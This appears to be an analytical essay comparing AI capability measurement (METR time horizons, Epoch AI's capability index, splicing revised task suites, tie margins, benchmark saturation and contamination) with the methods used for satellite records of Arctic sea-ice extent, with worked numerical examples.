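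Suppose METR tests models A and B on both an old and a new task suite, and a later model, C, only on the new one.

| Model | Horizon on old suite (hours) | Horizon on new suite (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | not tested | 12 |

A's horizon is 1.25 times as long on the new suite as on the old one, and B's is 1.2 times as long. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 1.22, so C's 12 hours on the new suite correspond to about 9.8 hours on the old scale. Joining two series this way is called splicing.

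An analyst who skips this step and compares B's 5 hours on the old suite with C's 12 hours on the new one will conclude that the horizon grew by a factor of 2.4. On the new suite alone, it doubled, from 6 hours to 12. If C came out four months after B, the mistake would shorten the estimated doubling time from 4 months to 3.2.

The figure of 9.8 hours assumes that the new suite multiplies every horizon by about the same amount. But the suite added exactly one hour to both A and B, and if it does that for every model, C's old-scale horizon is 11 hours. The ratio also fell from A to B, and if it keeps falling at the same rate as horizons get longer, that horizon is about 11.7 hours. All three rules fit A and B about equally well, so choosing between them would take more linking models, including some with horizons close to C's.

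### METR's revisions in 2026

METR faced this problem in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, as METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Only 102 tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

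It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. A few, such as GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and the rest were too far behind the frontier on release to affect the trend. The change affected the re-estimated models unevenly, as seven of them show.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
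|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single ratio converts one column into the other. A horizon of 10 hours on the new suite would convert to 6.5 hours on the old one if GPT-5 were the only linking model, and to 9 hours if Claude Opus 4.5 were. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 on the old suite and 1.5 on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would give a factor of 2.3, which is higher than on either suite alone.

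The large falls for GPT-4 may have occurred because its horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian identified, where changing a few tasks can move it a long way. It would make more sense to join two suites on a scale of difficulty for AI, as their method allows, and then convert the result to hours.

The estimates for the older models fell and most of those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper even though the models themselves had not changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

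METR's two trend lines also use slightly different sets of models, which could account for some of the difference between them. A rough check is to use only the first and last models in the table, which were released 986 days apart. Their old horizons imply a doubling time of about 172 days, and their new ones imply about 151. The new tasks therefore make the trend faster, but perhaps by less than the two trend lines suggest.

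METR notes that 131 days lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It also concedes that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. Their estimates should therefore agree more closely than the interval implies. ErnestScribbler's robustness check does not settle the matter either, because it varied the human completion times, not the choice of tasks.

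METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considered the new suite better and accepted a slight change in what the time horizon measures. Converting between old and new instruments is the hardest part of the sea-ice method to copy. SSMIS and AMSR2 give different readings of the same ice, so there is one correct value for both to approach. But if two task suites contain different mixes of work, their horizons can differ and both be correct, and a conversion between them only describes how a particular group of models performed.

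For the long trend from 2019, METR had no new figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it joined their old figures to the new ones without conversion. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old suite, but this is weak evidence that the join is sound. If GPT-3.5's figure would have fallen on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, its old figure is too high for the new scale and the combined trend is too shallow.

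### Changing one thing at a time

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing both the tasks and the software could have made it impossible to tell which had affected the results. METR avoided this by testing three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
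|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

The software makes hardly any difference on the new tasks, but on the old ones GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17 percent on the old tasks, while the new tasks raised it by 23 percent on the old software. If METR had published only the first and last columns, readers would have seen a rise of 27 percent without knowing that the software had any effect. Meier's comparison of AMSR2 with both the preliminary and the final SSMIS figures similarly shows how much two versions of the record differ even without a new sensor.

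The March 2026 correction changed METR's curve-fitting but not the tasks or the attempts. The fitting had included a penalty on steep slopes, a standard way to stop estimates from swinging too far. Here it was a mistake, because it made all the curves slightly too shallow and so exaggerated strong models' horizons. METR reported that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less.

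A cut of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had appeared to double five times in 20 months, and only the last model needed correcting, the doubling time would rise from 4.0 months to about 4.3. This revision made progress look slightly slower, after the January revision had made it look faster.

METR could correct the whole series, including models it can no longer test, because it still had the results of every attempt. Sea-ice researchers can likewise recalculate concentrations from the original brightness temperatures. With stored results, a publisher can fix a calculation mistake decades later, but it can't find out how a withdrawn model would have done on a task the model never attempted.

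In November METR changed the tasks again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues' reported doubling time of 3.6 months comes from this update.

METR's headline doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months come from different tasks and cover different periods, so the decline does not by itself show a steady acceleration. On the January suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days, or less than three months, so the November figure is slower by that comparison. The revisions have also confused news coverage. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure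 was seven.

Anyone who checks the 3.6-month doubling time against published horizons runs into the splicing problem. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and the best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached 47 hours. Growth may have been slower at the start of the period, or the new tasks may give shorter horizons than the old ones would have. To distinguish these explanations, we need horizons for the same older models on both task suites, with enough models to show whether the conversion between them changes as horizons get longer.

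Some of the November tasks don't belong in the same series. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged the quality of the results. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are useful for comparison over time, but they can't sensibly be converted into the earlier pass-or-fail results, so they should have their own chart.

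### Linking many benchmarks at once

The ECI routinely joins benchmarks, so there is no single day when a new test replaces an old one. Epoch AI has scores for around 200 models, and how consistent its scale is depends on how many of them have scores on more than one benchmark and where those scores fall.

A score near the middle of a benchmark's range gives a much more precise estimate of a model's capability than one near either end. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a model's score could be wrong by 3 percentage points. The error in the model's estimated capability is about 1.2 ECI points if it scores 50 percent, and about 6.3 points if it scores 95 percent. A perfect score only shows that the model is well above the benchmark's level. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25 percent however weak it is. Two benchmarks could therefore share 20 models and still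 be poorly linked if all 20 failed nearly everything on the harder test.

If one model has taken both tests, and each score measures its capability to within 2 points, the estimated gap between the benchmarks' difficulties has an error of about 2.8 points. With eight such models and independent errors, the error would be 1 point. Comparing a 2021 model with a 2026 one may require several links, and the errors accumulate. Four links with one model each give an error of about 5.7 points, which is more than four months of progress at 15 points a year. With eight models per link, the error is about 2 points. The actual ECI has many routes between most benchmarks, which reduces the error, but a new benchmark with few results lacks that advantage.

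Adding more models to the overlap between two benchmarks helps only if the models have different strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, tend to be weak at GeoBench. If they were the only models with scores on both GeoBench and a new benchmark, Epoch AI's procedure would overestimate GeoBench's difficulty relative to the new one, and adding ten more Claude models would not correct the error. A good overlap needs models from several companies and at several levels of capability, just as a good overlap between satellites needs to cover a whole year.

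When a company withdraws an old model, its existing scores stay in the data and still link the benchmarks it was tested on, so its capability estimate remains useful. But nobody can run the model on a new benchmark, and if faulty questions are removed from an old one, nobody can retest it on the corrected version. Epoch AI must then keep a score from a slightly different test or drop it. As more models disappear, the early part of the scale comes to depend on a fixed set of results that outsiders can no longer check.

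Overlapping measurements have to be made before the old model or sensor is withdrawn. METR ran two OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with its old software before OpenAI retired them. Climate agencies try to do the same with satellites. Japan launched AMSR3 in June 2025 while its predecessor, AMSR2, was still working.

A publisher of an AI indicator could also keep a permanent set of reference models whose weights anyone can download, run them on every new suite with both the old and the new software, and publish how much their scores changed. Open-weight models can't disappear as a company's online service can. But they are usually behind the frontier, and METR's January revision changed scores by different amounts at different points on the scale. Covering the top of the scale would require companies to let testers keep using older frontier models after customers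 had moved on.

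## Measurement error, ties and record claims

In spring 2026, NSIDC reported that the Arctic winter maximum had tied the 2025 record low, while the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) reported a new record. Both used the same satellite sensor and found almost the same small drop from 2025. NSIDC called it a tie because it counts a difference only if it exceeds a threshold based on the error in its figures.

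A record is accurate if its figures are close to the true amount of ice, and consistent if its errors stay the same from year to year. The sea-ice record is much more consistent than accurate.

### Six answers for the same September

Nobody has a perfect map of polar ice to check the satellite figures against, so Meier and Stewart compared six published products with each other for the years 2015 to 2017. The table shows the products' Arctic minimums in millions of square kilometres.

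| Product | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Change, 2015–16 | Change, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAXA | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.49 | −0.28 | +0.46 |
| University of Bremen | 4.39 | 4.06 | 4.72 | −0.33 | +0.66 |
| NSIDC's Sea Ice Index | 4.43 | 4.17 | 4.67 | −0.26 | +0.50 |
| MASIE (USNIC and NSIDC) | 4.53 | 4.30 | 4.66 | −0.23 | +0.36 |
| NASA's Bootstrap | 4.85 | 4.54 | 4.91 | −0.31 | +0.37 |
| OSISAF | 5.29 | 5.01 | 5.41 | −0.28 | +0.40 |

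The highest and lowest figures for each year are almost 1 million square kilometres apart, or 20 to 24 percent of NSIDC's figure. About half of that spread comes from OSISAF, which at the time had no weather filter and so counted some false ice. JAXA's figures are the lowest, probably because its sharper images blur the ice edge less, but they may also miss thin or melting ice. Across all seasons and both poles, the figures typically differ by 0.5 to 1 million square kilometres. The ice edge is so long that moving it by only 25 to 75 kilometres, or one to three grid cells, changes the extent by 1 million square kilometres.

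The products agree much more closely on change. All six show a fall from 2015 to 2016 and a larger rise the year after. As with a fixed threshold, an error that is the same every year cancels out in comparisons between years and doesn't affect the trend. Consistency therefore matters more than accuracy for a climate record.

To measure consistency, Meier and Stewart recalculated the Sea Ice Index using data from three satellites with the same type of sensor, two versions of the raw readings, and stricter and looser weather filters. One version gave a September extent averaging 164,000 square kilometres below the baseline. They ignored that offset and measured only how much the difference from the baseline varied. For September, the standard deviation was 18,000 square kilometres for the choice of sensor data and 5,000 for the filter. Together these give √(18,000² + 5,000²), or about 19,000,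 and doubling that gives an uncertainty of 38,000 square kilometres. The March uncertainty is 34,000.

Errors of that size hardly affect the long trend. The formula for the uncertainty of a slope shows that independent errors of 19,000 square kilometres in each year's figure add an uncertainty of only about 200 square kilometres a year to a 48-year trend. NSIDC estimates that the September minimum is shrinking by about 74,000 square kilometres a year.

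But the test can't detect errors that all three satellites share. It would miss the error if meltwater distorted all their readings more in one summer than in another. Such errors seem to matter, because in the table the products' estimates of the rise from 2016 to 2017 range from 0.36 to 0.66 million.

### Errors that a longer record won't remove

Wernecke, Lavergne and colleagues separated random from systematic errors in sea-ice area, rather than extent, in *Uncertainty of the satellite-retrieved sea-ice area record and its trend* (2026). They used OSISAF's estimate of the error in each cell to generate 50 versions of the daily ice maps, with random errors that were similar in neighbouring cells and on consecutive days. They used the spread of the 50 totals to measure the uncertainty in area. The standard deviation for monthly Arctic area averaged 0.10 million square kilometres and was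 largest in June, when melting leaves a long, diffuse ice edge.

That is about five times the 19,000 that Meier and Stewart found for September extent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an error in any cell's concentration changes the area but affects the extent only if the concentration is near the 15 percent threshold. But anyone who ranks years by monthly area needs a much wider margin than NSIDC uses for extent.

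The study's results on trends are more important. Random errors alone would make the Arctic trend uncertain by about 11,000 square kilometres per decade. Trends differ between products by much more, typically around 10 percent. In one earlier comparison that Wernecke and colleagues cite, the spread was about 50,000 square kilometres per decade, on a trend of just over 500,000.

Choices about how to join sensors, mask coastlines or fill gaps can produce a slow drift that looks like a real trend. More years of data reduce random errors but not this drift. The small uncertainty that Meier and Stewart report is therefore suitable for comparing nearby years in one product, but it understates the uncertainty of the long trend. The decline itself isn't in doubt, since an error of 10 percent would leave most of it.

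### When two years count as tied

NSIDC treats extents within 40,000 square kilometres of each other as tied. This threshold follows Meier and Stewart's proposal and is rounded up from the September uncertainty of 38,000 square kilometres.

The margin of 40,000 is a little narrow because both years' measurements contain errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 19,000, the difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of 19,000 × √2, or about 27,000, and two standard deviations are about 54,000. Two years with exactly the same extent would appear to differ by more than the margin about 14 percent of the time.

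NSIDC first publishes preliminary values and replaces them with final ones months later. Meier and Stewart put the uncertainty between the two at about 100,000 square kilometres. NSIDC's *2025 Arctic sea ice minimum squeezes into the ten lowest minimums* (2025) contains an example. The preliminary minimums were 4.23 million square kilometres for 2023 and 4.28 million for 2024, so 2023 was lower by slightly more than the margin for a tie. The final figures are 4.26 million for 2023 and 4.25 million for 2024, which is a tie, with 2024 slightly lower.

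The 2026 winter maximum was 14.29 million square kilometres, against 14.31 million in 2025. The gap of 20,000 square kilometres is half the margin, so NSIDC called it a tie. Even so, the March uncertainty implies roughly an 80 percent chance that the true 2026 maximum was lower, assuming independent errors.

JAXA's *Arctic Winter Sea-Ice Extent Fails to Expand and Sets a New Record* (2026) reported a new record low rather than a tie. *Arctic Winter Sea Ice Hits Lowest Extent on Satellite Record in 2026* (Mansfield, 2026) gives the Japanese maximum as 13.76 million square kilometres, about 30,000 square kilometres below the previous year's. That difference would also count as a tie under NSIDC's rule, although Meier and Stewart calculated the margin only for NSIDC's data. Both datasets put 2026 slightly below 2025, but both rely on AMSR2, so they could share an error.

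The Watchers' *NASA and JAXA data show another record-low Arctic winter sea-ice season* (2026) compares the two maximums, which differ by 0.53 million square kilometres, more than 25 times the gap between NSIDC's two years. USNIC, using its own method, ranked 2026 second lowest since its series began in 2006. The same winter was therefore a tie, a record or the second lowest, depending on the organisation, though all three found exceptionally little ice.

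The 2026 summer minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres produced a similar disagreement. NSIDC ranked it tied for tenth with 2008 (4.59 million), 2025 (4.60) and 2010 (4.62). Thoman used the same data and ranked it eleventh, tied only with 2025. He seems to have counted the 10,000 square kilometres between 2008 and 2026 as a real difference. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees both can't tell that without knowing the rule for ties.

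The tie for tenth place also depends on the change of sensor. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from AMSR2, which reads up to 150,000 square kilometres lower in summer than the older sensors used for 2008 and 2010. Adding back the full 150,000 would raise both recent years to 4.75 million. They would then no longer tie with 2008 and 2010, would be above 2017 (4.67 million), and would rank thirteenth at best. A correction of 70,000 would also break the tie with 2008 and 2010.

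The long decline would hardly change. At 4.75 million square kilometers, the 2026 minimum would still be more than 10 percent below every minimum before 2007, and 1.47 million below the 1981 to 2010 average. Meier and Stewart warned that comparisons between sensors are less certain, so NSIDC should probably use a wider margin for those comparisons than its usual 40,000 square kilometers.

### Whether to combine the products

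If several products measure the same ice, averaging them might cancel some of their errors. Diebold, Göbel and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Combination of Arctic Sea Ice Extent Measures*, looked for the best weights for four of them: the Sea Ice Index, NASA's Bootstrap, JAXA and Bremen. Their model treats each product as a distorted reading of a true extent that nobody observes:

measured extent = c + λ × true extent + random error

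In the model, each product has its own offset c, stretch λ and typical size of error, and the true extent follows a seasonal cycle with a smooth trend for each calendar month. The researchers estimated these together, giving less weight to products that deviated more from the common pattern.

Almost all the weight went to the Sea Ice Index. Its estimated error variance was 0.0003, compared with 0.0146 for Bremen, 0.0236 for JAXA and 0.0361 for Bootstrap. If the errors were independent, the best weights would be proportional to the inverse of each variance, and the Sea Ice Index would get about 96 percent. Diebold and colleagues concluded that researchers could use it alone.

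That conclusion is uncertain because the standard error of the 0.0003 estimate is 0.0042, or 14 times the estimate. If the true variance were one standard error above the estimate, the same calculation would give the Sea Ice Index a weight of about 62 percent. In addition, Bremen used the same NASA algorithm as NSIDC until 2003, so some of the agreement that favours the Sea Ice Index comes from shared methods.

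The combined estimate can't establish the true ice extent either, because the researchers had to assume that one product had no bias. Choosing Bootstrap instead of the Sea Ice Index as the unbiased product raised the combined estimate by about 0.5 million square kilometres when the Sea Ice Index read 14 million, and by about 0.8 million when it read 5 million. The data don't favour either choice, just as benchmark scores can't determine where zero belongs on the ECI.

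### How uncertain a time horizon is

METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If a few tasks have a large influence, the result varies a lot between samples and the interval is wide. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data do very little to constrain the upper end.

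The interval runs from 1.2 doublings below the estimate to 2.5 above it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about four months of progress below and nine months above. NSIDC's uncertainty of 38,000 square kilometres is about six months of the long-term decline in ice. Relative to its trend, the time horizon is not much less precise than sea-ice extent. But close results are more common in AI, because new frontier models appear every few months and the Arctic has only one minimum a year.

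The interval mostly reflects which tasks METR happened to choose. METR has also tested how much the figure, which already includes its March correction, would change under other reasonable decisions.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | none |
| Other curve shapes, largest effect | about 8 h | −0.6 |
| Correcting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | −0.7 |
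| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.7 |
| Private tasks and corrected times | 5 h 20 min | −1.2 |

The correction for human times is needed because the longest recorded times are the most likely to be too long. METR can't remove those errors, so it added more of them, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended the relationship back to zero error. The method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60 percent.

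The private-task figure leaves out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that anyone can read online. Removing them changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a few public machine-learning problems. METR suspects this mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

The published interval extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it, yet most of the alternatives METR tried lower the horizon. Combining private tasks, corrected human times and one of two other curves gives 5 hours 9 minutes or 5 hours 13 minutes, depending on the curve, both just below the bottom of the interval. The 12-hour estimate therefore seems fairly generous. Correcting the human times made little difference to the estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so this error doesn't cancel out of the trend as a constant bias would.

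### A tie rule in doublings

A rule like NSIDC's would have to use ratios, because an error of one hour is trivial for a 12-hour horizon and huge for a 10-minute one. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of two models' horizons, in doublings, and let r be the correlation between the errors. The models tie if the gap between them is smaller than

2√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Both models take largely the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and some of them cancel out when the models are compared. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so readers can't tell from its intervals how much the errors cancel. If each standard error is half a doubling, as GPT-5's interval suggested, the margin is one doubling with a correlation of 0.5, 1.4 doublings with no correlation, and 0.6 with a correlation of 0.8. METR could find the margin without running new tests by repeatedly drawing the same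 sample of tasks for both models and recording the ratio of their time horizons each time.

The table applies the one-doubling margin to five models from METR's January 2026 results.

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Tied with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | Claude Opus 4.5, o3 |
| o3 | 121 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | Claude Opus 4 |

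Every model ties with its neighbours in the ranking, but the top model's horizon is more than five times the bottom one's, so it would make no sense to rank them all joint first. The same problem could arise with ice extents of 4.25, 4.28 and 4.31 million square kilometres, where the middle year ties with both of the others but they don't tie with each other.

The simplest way to handle record claims is to compare each new model with the last one that set a clear record. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the starting point, o3 barely sets a record, GPT-5 ties with o3, and Opus 4.5 sets another record, 1.4 doublings above o3. A plain ranking would have produced three records instead of two.

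Even this margin is too small near the top of the suite. Opus 4.6's interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, and the interval for Opus 4.5 on the older suite was about as wide. Using 0.9 for both models and the same correlation gives a margin of 1.8 doublings. Opus 4.6's lead of 1.2 doublings over Opus 4.5 is then a tie, and would still be one if the March correction had cut Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20 percent. Opus 4.5's lead over o3 also becomes a tie. NSIDC can use one margin because its error is similar every September, but METR would need to calculate one for each pair of models.

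A 90 percent interval of 3 points either way on the ECI implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the scores must differ by about 5 points to rank one model above the other. That is four months of progress at 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 164, were therefore tied in September 2026.

### Level on the index, apart at work

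Two models can tie on an index and still differ in how useful they are. For example, a company might find that two models with the same ECI score average 82 and 65 percent on tasks taken from its own work.

The size of that gap in ECI points depends on how quickly scores on such tasks rise with capability. If the tasks behaved like WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, going from 65 to 82 percent would take about 11 ECI points, or nine months of progress. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it would take about 4 points, which is within the margin for a tie.

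Chance could also explain part of the gap. Suppose there were ten tasks, and the difference between the two models' grades had a standard deviation of 25 points across them. The average difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a gap of 17 would be only just significant.

Sea ice has a similar problem, because extent ignores thickness. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) describes a steady loss of thick, older ice through the 1990s and early 2000s. Two Septembers with the same extent can therefore have quite different amounts of ice, and measuring extent more precisely wouldn't reveal the difference. Similarly, a customer choosing between two models that tie on the ECI would learn more from trying both on their own work than from another decimal place in the index.

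## Where the comparison fails: tests that run out and tests that are trained for

NSIDC's methods are worth copying only if measuring AI is enough like measuring ice. Four assumptions have to hold:

1. There is one quantity to measure.
2. The instrument covers the whole range of that quantity.
3. Measuring the quantity does not change it.
4. Whoever does the measuring can observe everything relevant.

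Sea ice meets all of these fairly well. AI capability doesn't fully meet any of them, but some of the failures damage a published trend much more than others.

### Is there one thing to measure?

Ice covers a certain area of ocean whether or not anybody measures it. Extent leaves out thickness, so it doesn't measure the total amount of ice, but scientists know about this gap and can measure thickness separately.

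General capability is harder to measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite an essay in which Steinhardt compares METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Steinhardt argues that the chart could influence policy in the same way, not that its makers should copy the method. Nguyen and Fithian add that the Keeling Curve plots a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that other researchers can dispute and improve.

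Researchers infer a general capability when scores on different tests rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not just the number of them. A model could have fifty skills and no general ability in this sense, if being good at one didn't predict being good at the others.

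Today's models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models and 10 benchmarks using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain many scores. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many of them may measure much the same thing.

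Test results agree partly because models have improved over time. A 2025 model would outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age, which doesn't show that they reflect a single ability.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tried to remove this effect, using 96 versions of recent models with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to about 60 percent, so the passage of time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

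Zhu also tested whether one number is enough for prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either one general factor or three factors. For the four benchmarks based on paid or practical work, three factors explained only about an additional 4 percent of the variance in scores, and one factor did better when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, also accept that no single number can fully describe a model, though theirs predicts most scores well.

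A single scale is therefore a good summary of the benchmarks that exist. Whether it also predicts how models will do on other kinds of work depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies work on each one separately.

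The article's evidence slightly favours the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the data separated models that were good at using tools to carry out tasks, but weak at vision and advanced maths, from the rest. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on coding. This pattern was only borderline significant. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no company had trained for, but outsiders don't know what companies train on.

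### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's November 2026 update comes fairly close to that test. Software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. This also makes such tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each success. Newsroom America explains that the technique has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

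METR therefore added a few tasks that rely on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet by then some models could complete checkable tasks that take a person about a working week.

The contingent view predicts this, since models are furthest ahead where companies can most easily train them. But newer models get higher grades for evaluation design than models did a year earlier, so their judgement is improving too. Nobody can yet say how fast, because there are few judgement tasks and such work is, as METR's Matt Putz put it, "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

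A single trend could still be useful if all skills improve at a similar rate from different starting points, and there is some evidence that they do. In earlier work, METR found similar exponential growth across the fields it studied, although time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. At one doubling every seven months, a gap of that size puts visual computer use three to four years behind software.

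The reply doesn't cover every kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI could do it, both for understanding videos and across a broad range of economically useful tasks, so a time horizon means little for that work.

Areas of ocean can be added together, but a total for AI would need weights for coding, vision and judgement, and there is no natural way to choose them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that every available scale, including the ECI, measures something related to capability but not identical to it. A publisher can avoid part of this problem by claiming less. For example, "length of well-specified software task" is a much better description of what METR measures than "AI capability" is.

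### What happens near the top of the scale

Satellite sensors can register any ice concentration from open water to solid ice, so Arctic sea ice can never exceed what NSIDC can measure. AI benchmarks, however, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A study by Akhtar and colleagues, which Zhu cites, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were already saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

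Each test covers only a small part of the range of difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92 percent in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a maths competition. By August 2025, less than two and a half years later, GPT-5 scored 91 percent on the mock competition and 27 percent on the much harder FrontierMath.

METR's scale is in hours and has no maximum, but its estimates depend on having enough tasks that the best models sometimes fail. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and a model passes five. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, those rates correspond to horizons of 1.4 and 180 hours. If the model passes 20 of 40 such tasks, the range narrows to between 5 and 49 hours. Results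 on shorter tasks help to rule out the low values, but without tasks longer than 16 hours, the suite has little to rule out the high ones.

Running each task more often doesn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts at the same task were independent, a model's attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of cases. In METR's data this happened in 83 percent, so a repeated attempt usually has the same result. METR needs more long tasks, and it acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

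In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding roughly 40. Seven weeks later she revisited the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 hours, close to the five-hour record at the time of her forecast, to 66 hours, far beyond her 40. The measurement therefore couldn't show whether AI had barely improved since January or had already passed her high estimate for December.

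Sea-ice extent also has a limit, since it can't fall below zero. At the long-term rate of loss, the September minimum would take nearly 50 years to fall from its 2026 level to the ice-free threshold of 1 million square kilometres, although steeper fitted trends reach it in the 2040s or 2050s. After that, the September figure would reflect little of any further warming, because there would be little ice left to lose.

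If the September sea-ice extent reached zero, NSIDC could follow the August or October extent, or the number of ice-free weeks, using the same sensors and grid. When AI models score near the maximum on a benchmark, someone has to write a new one and link its scores to those of the old one. A September extent of zero would also be an important fact about the Arctic, whereas a perfect benchmark score shows mainly that the test was too easy.

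### Training for the test

Publishing sea-ice data doesn't directly affect the ice. Governments might cut emissions after seeing NSIDC's chart, and the ice might eventually recover, but the measured extent would then be higher because there really was more ice.

Companies respond to benchmarks because customers and investors read them. Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. METR's chart remains accurate if a company achieves a longer time horizon by building a model that is better at long software jobs, but it becomes misleading if the company raises the score without improving that ability.

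The simplest way training can inflate a score is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, perhaps by accident. The model can then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model would score 60 percent on a benchmark without contamination, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. Its score rises to 64 percent. On a benchmark with an ECI slope of 0.08, this looks like a gain of about 2 ECI points, or nearly two months of progress at 15 points a year.

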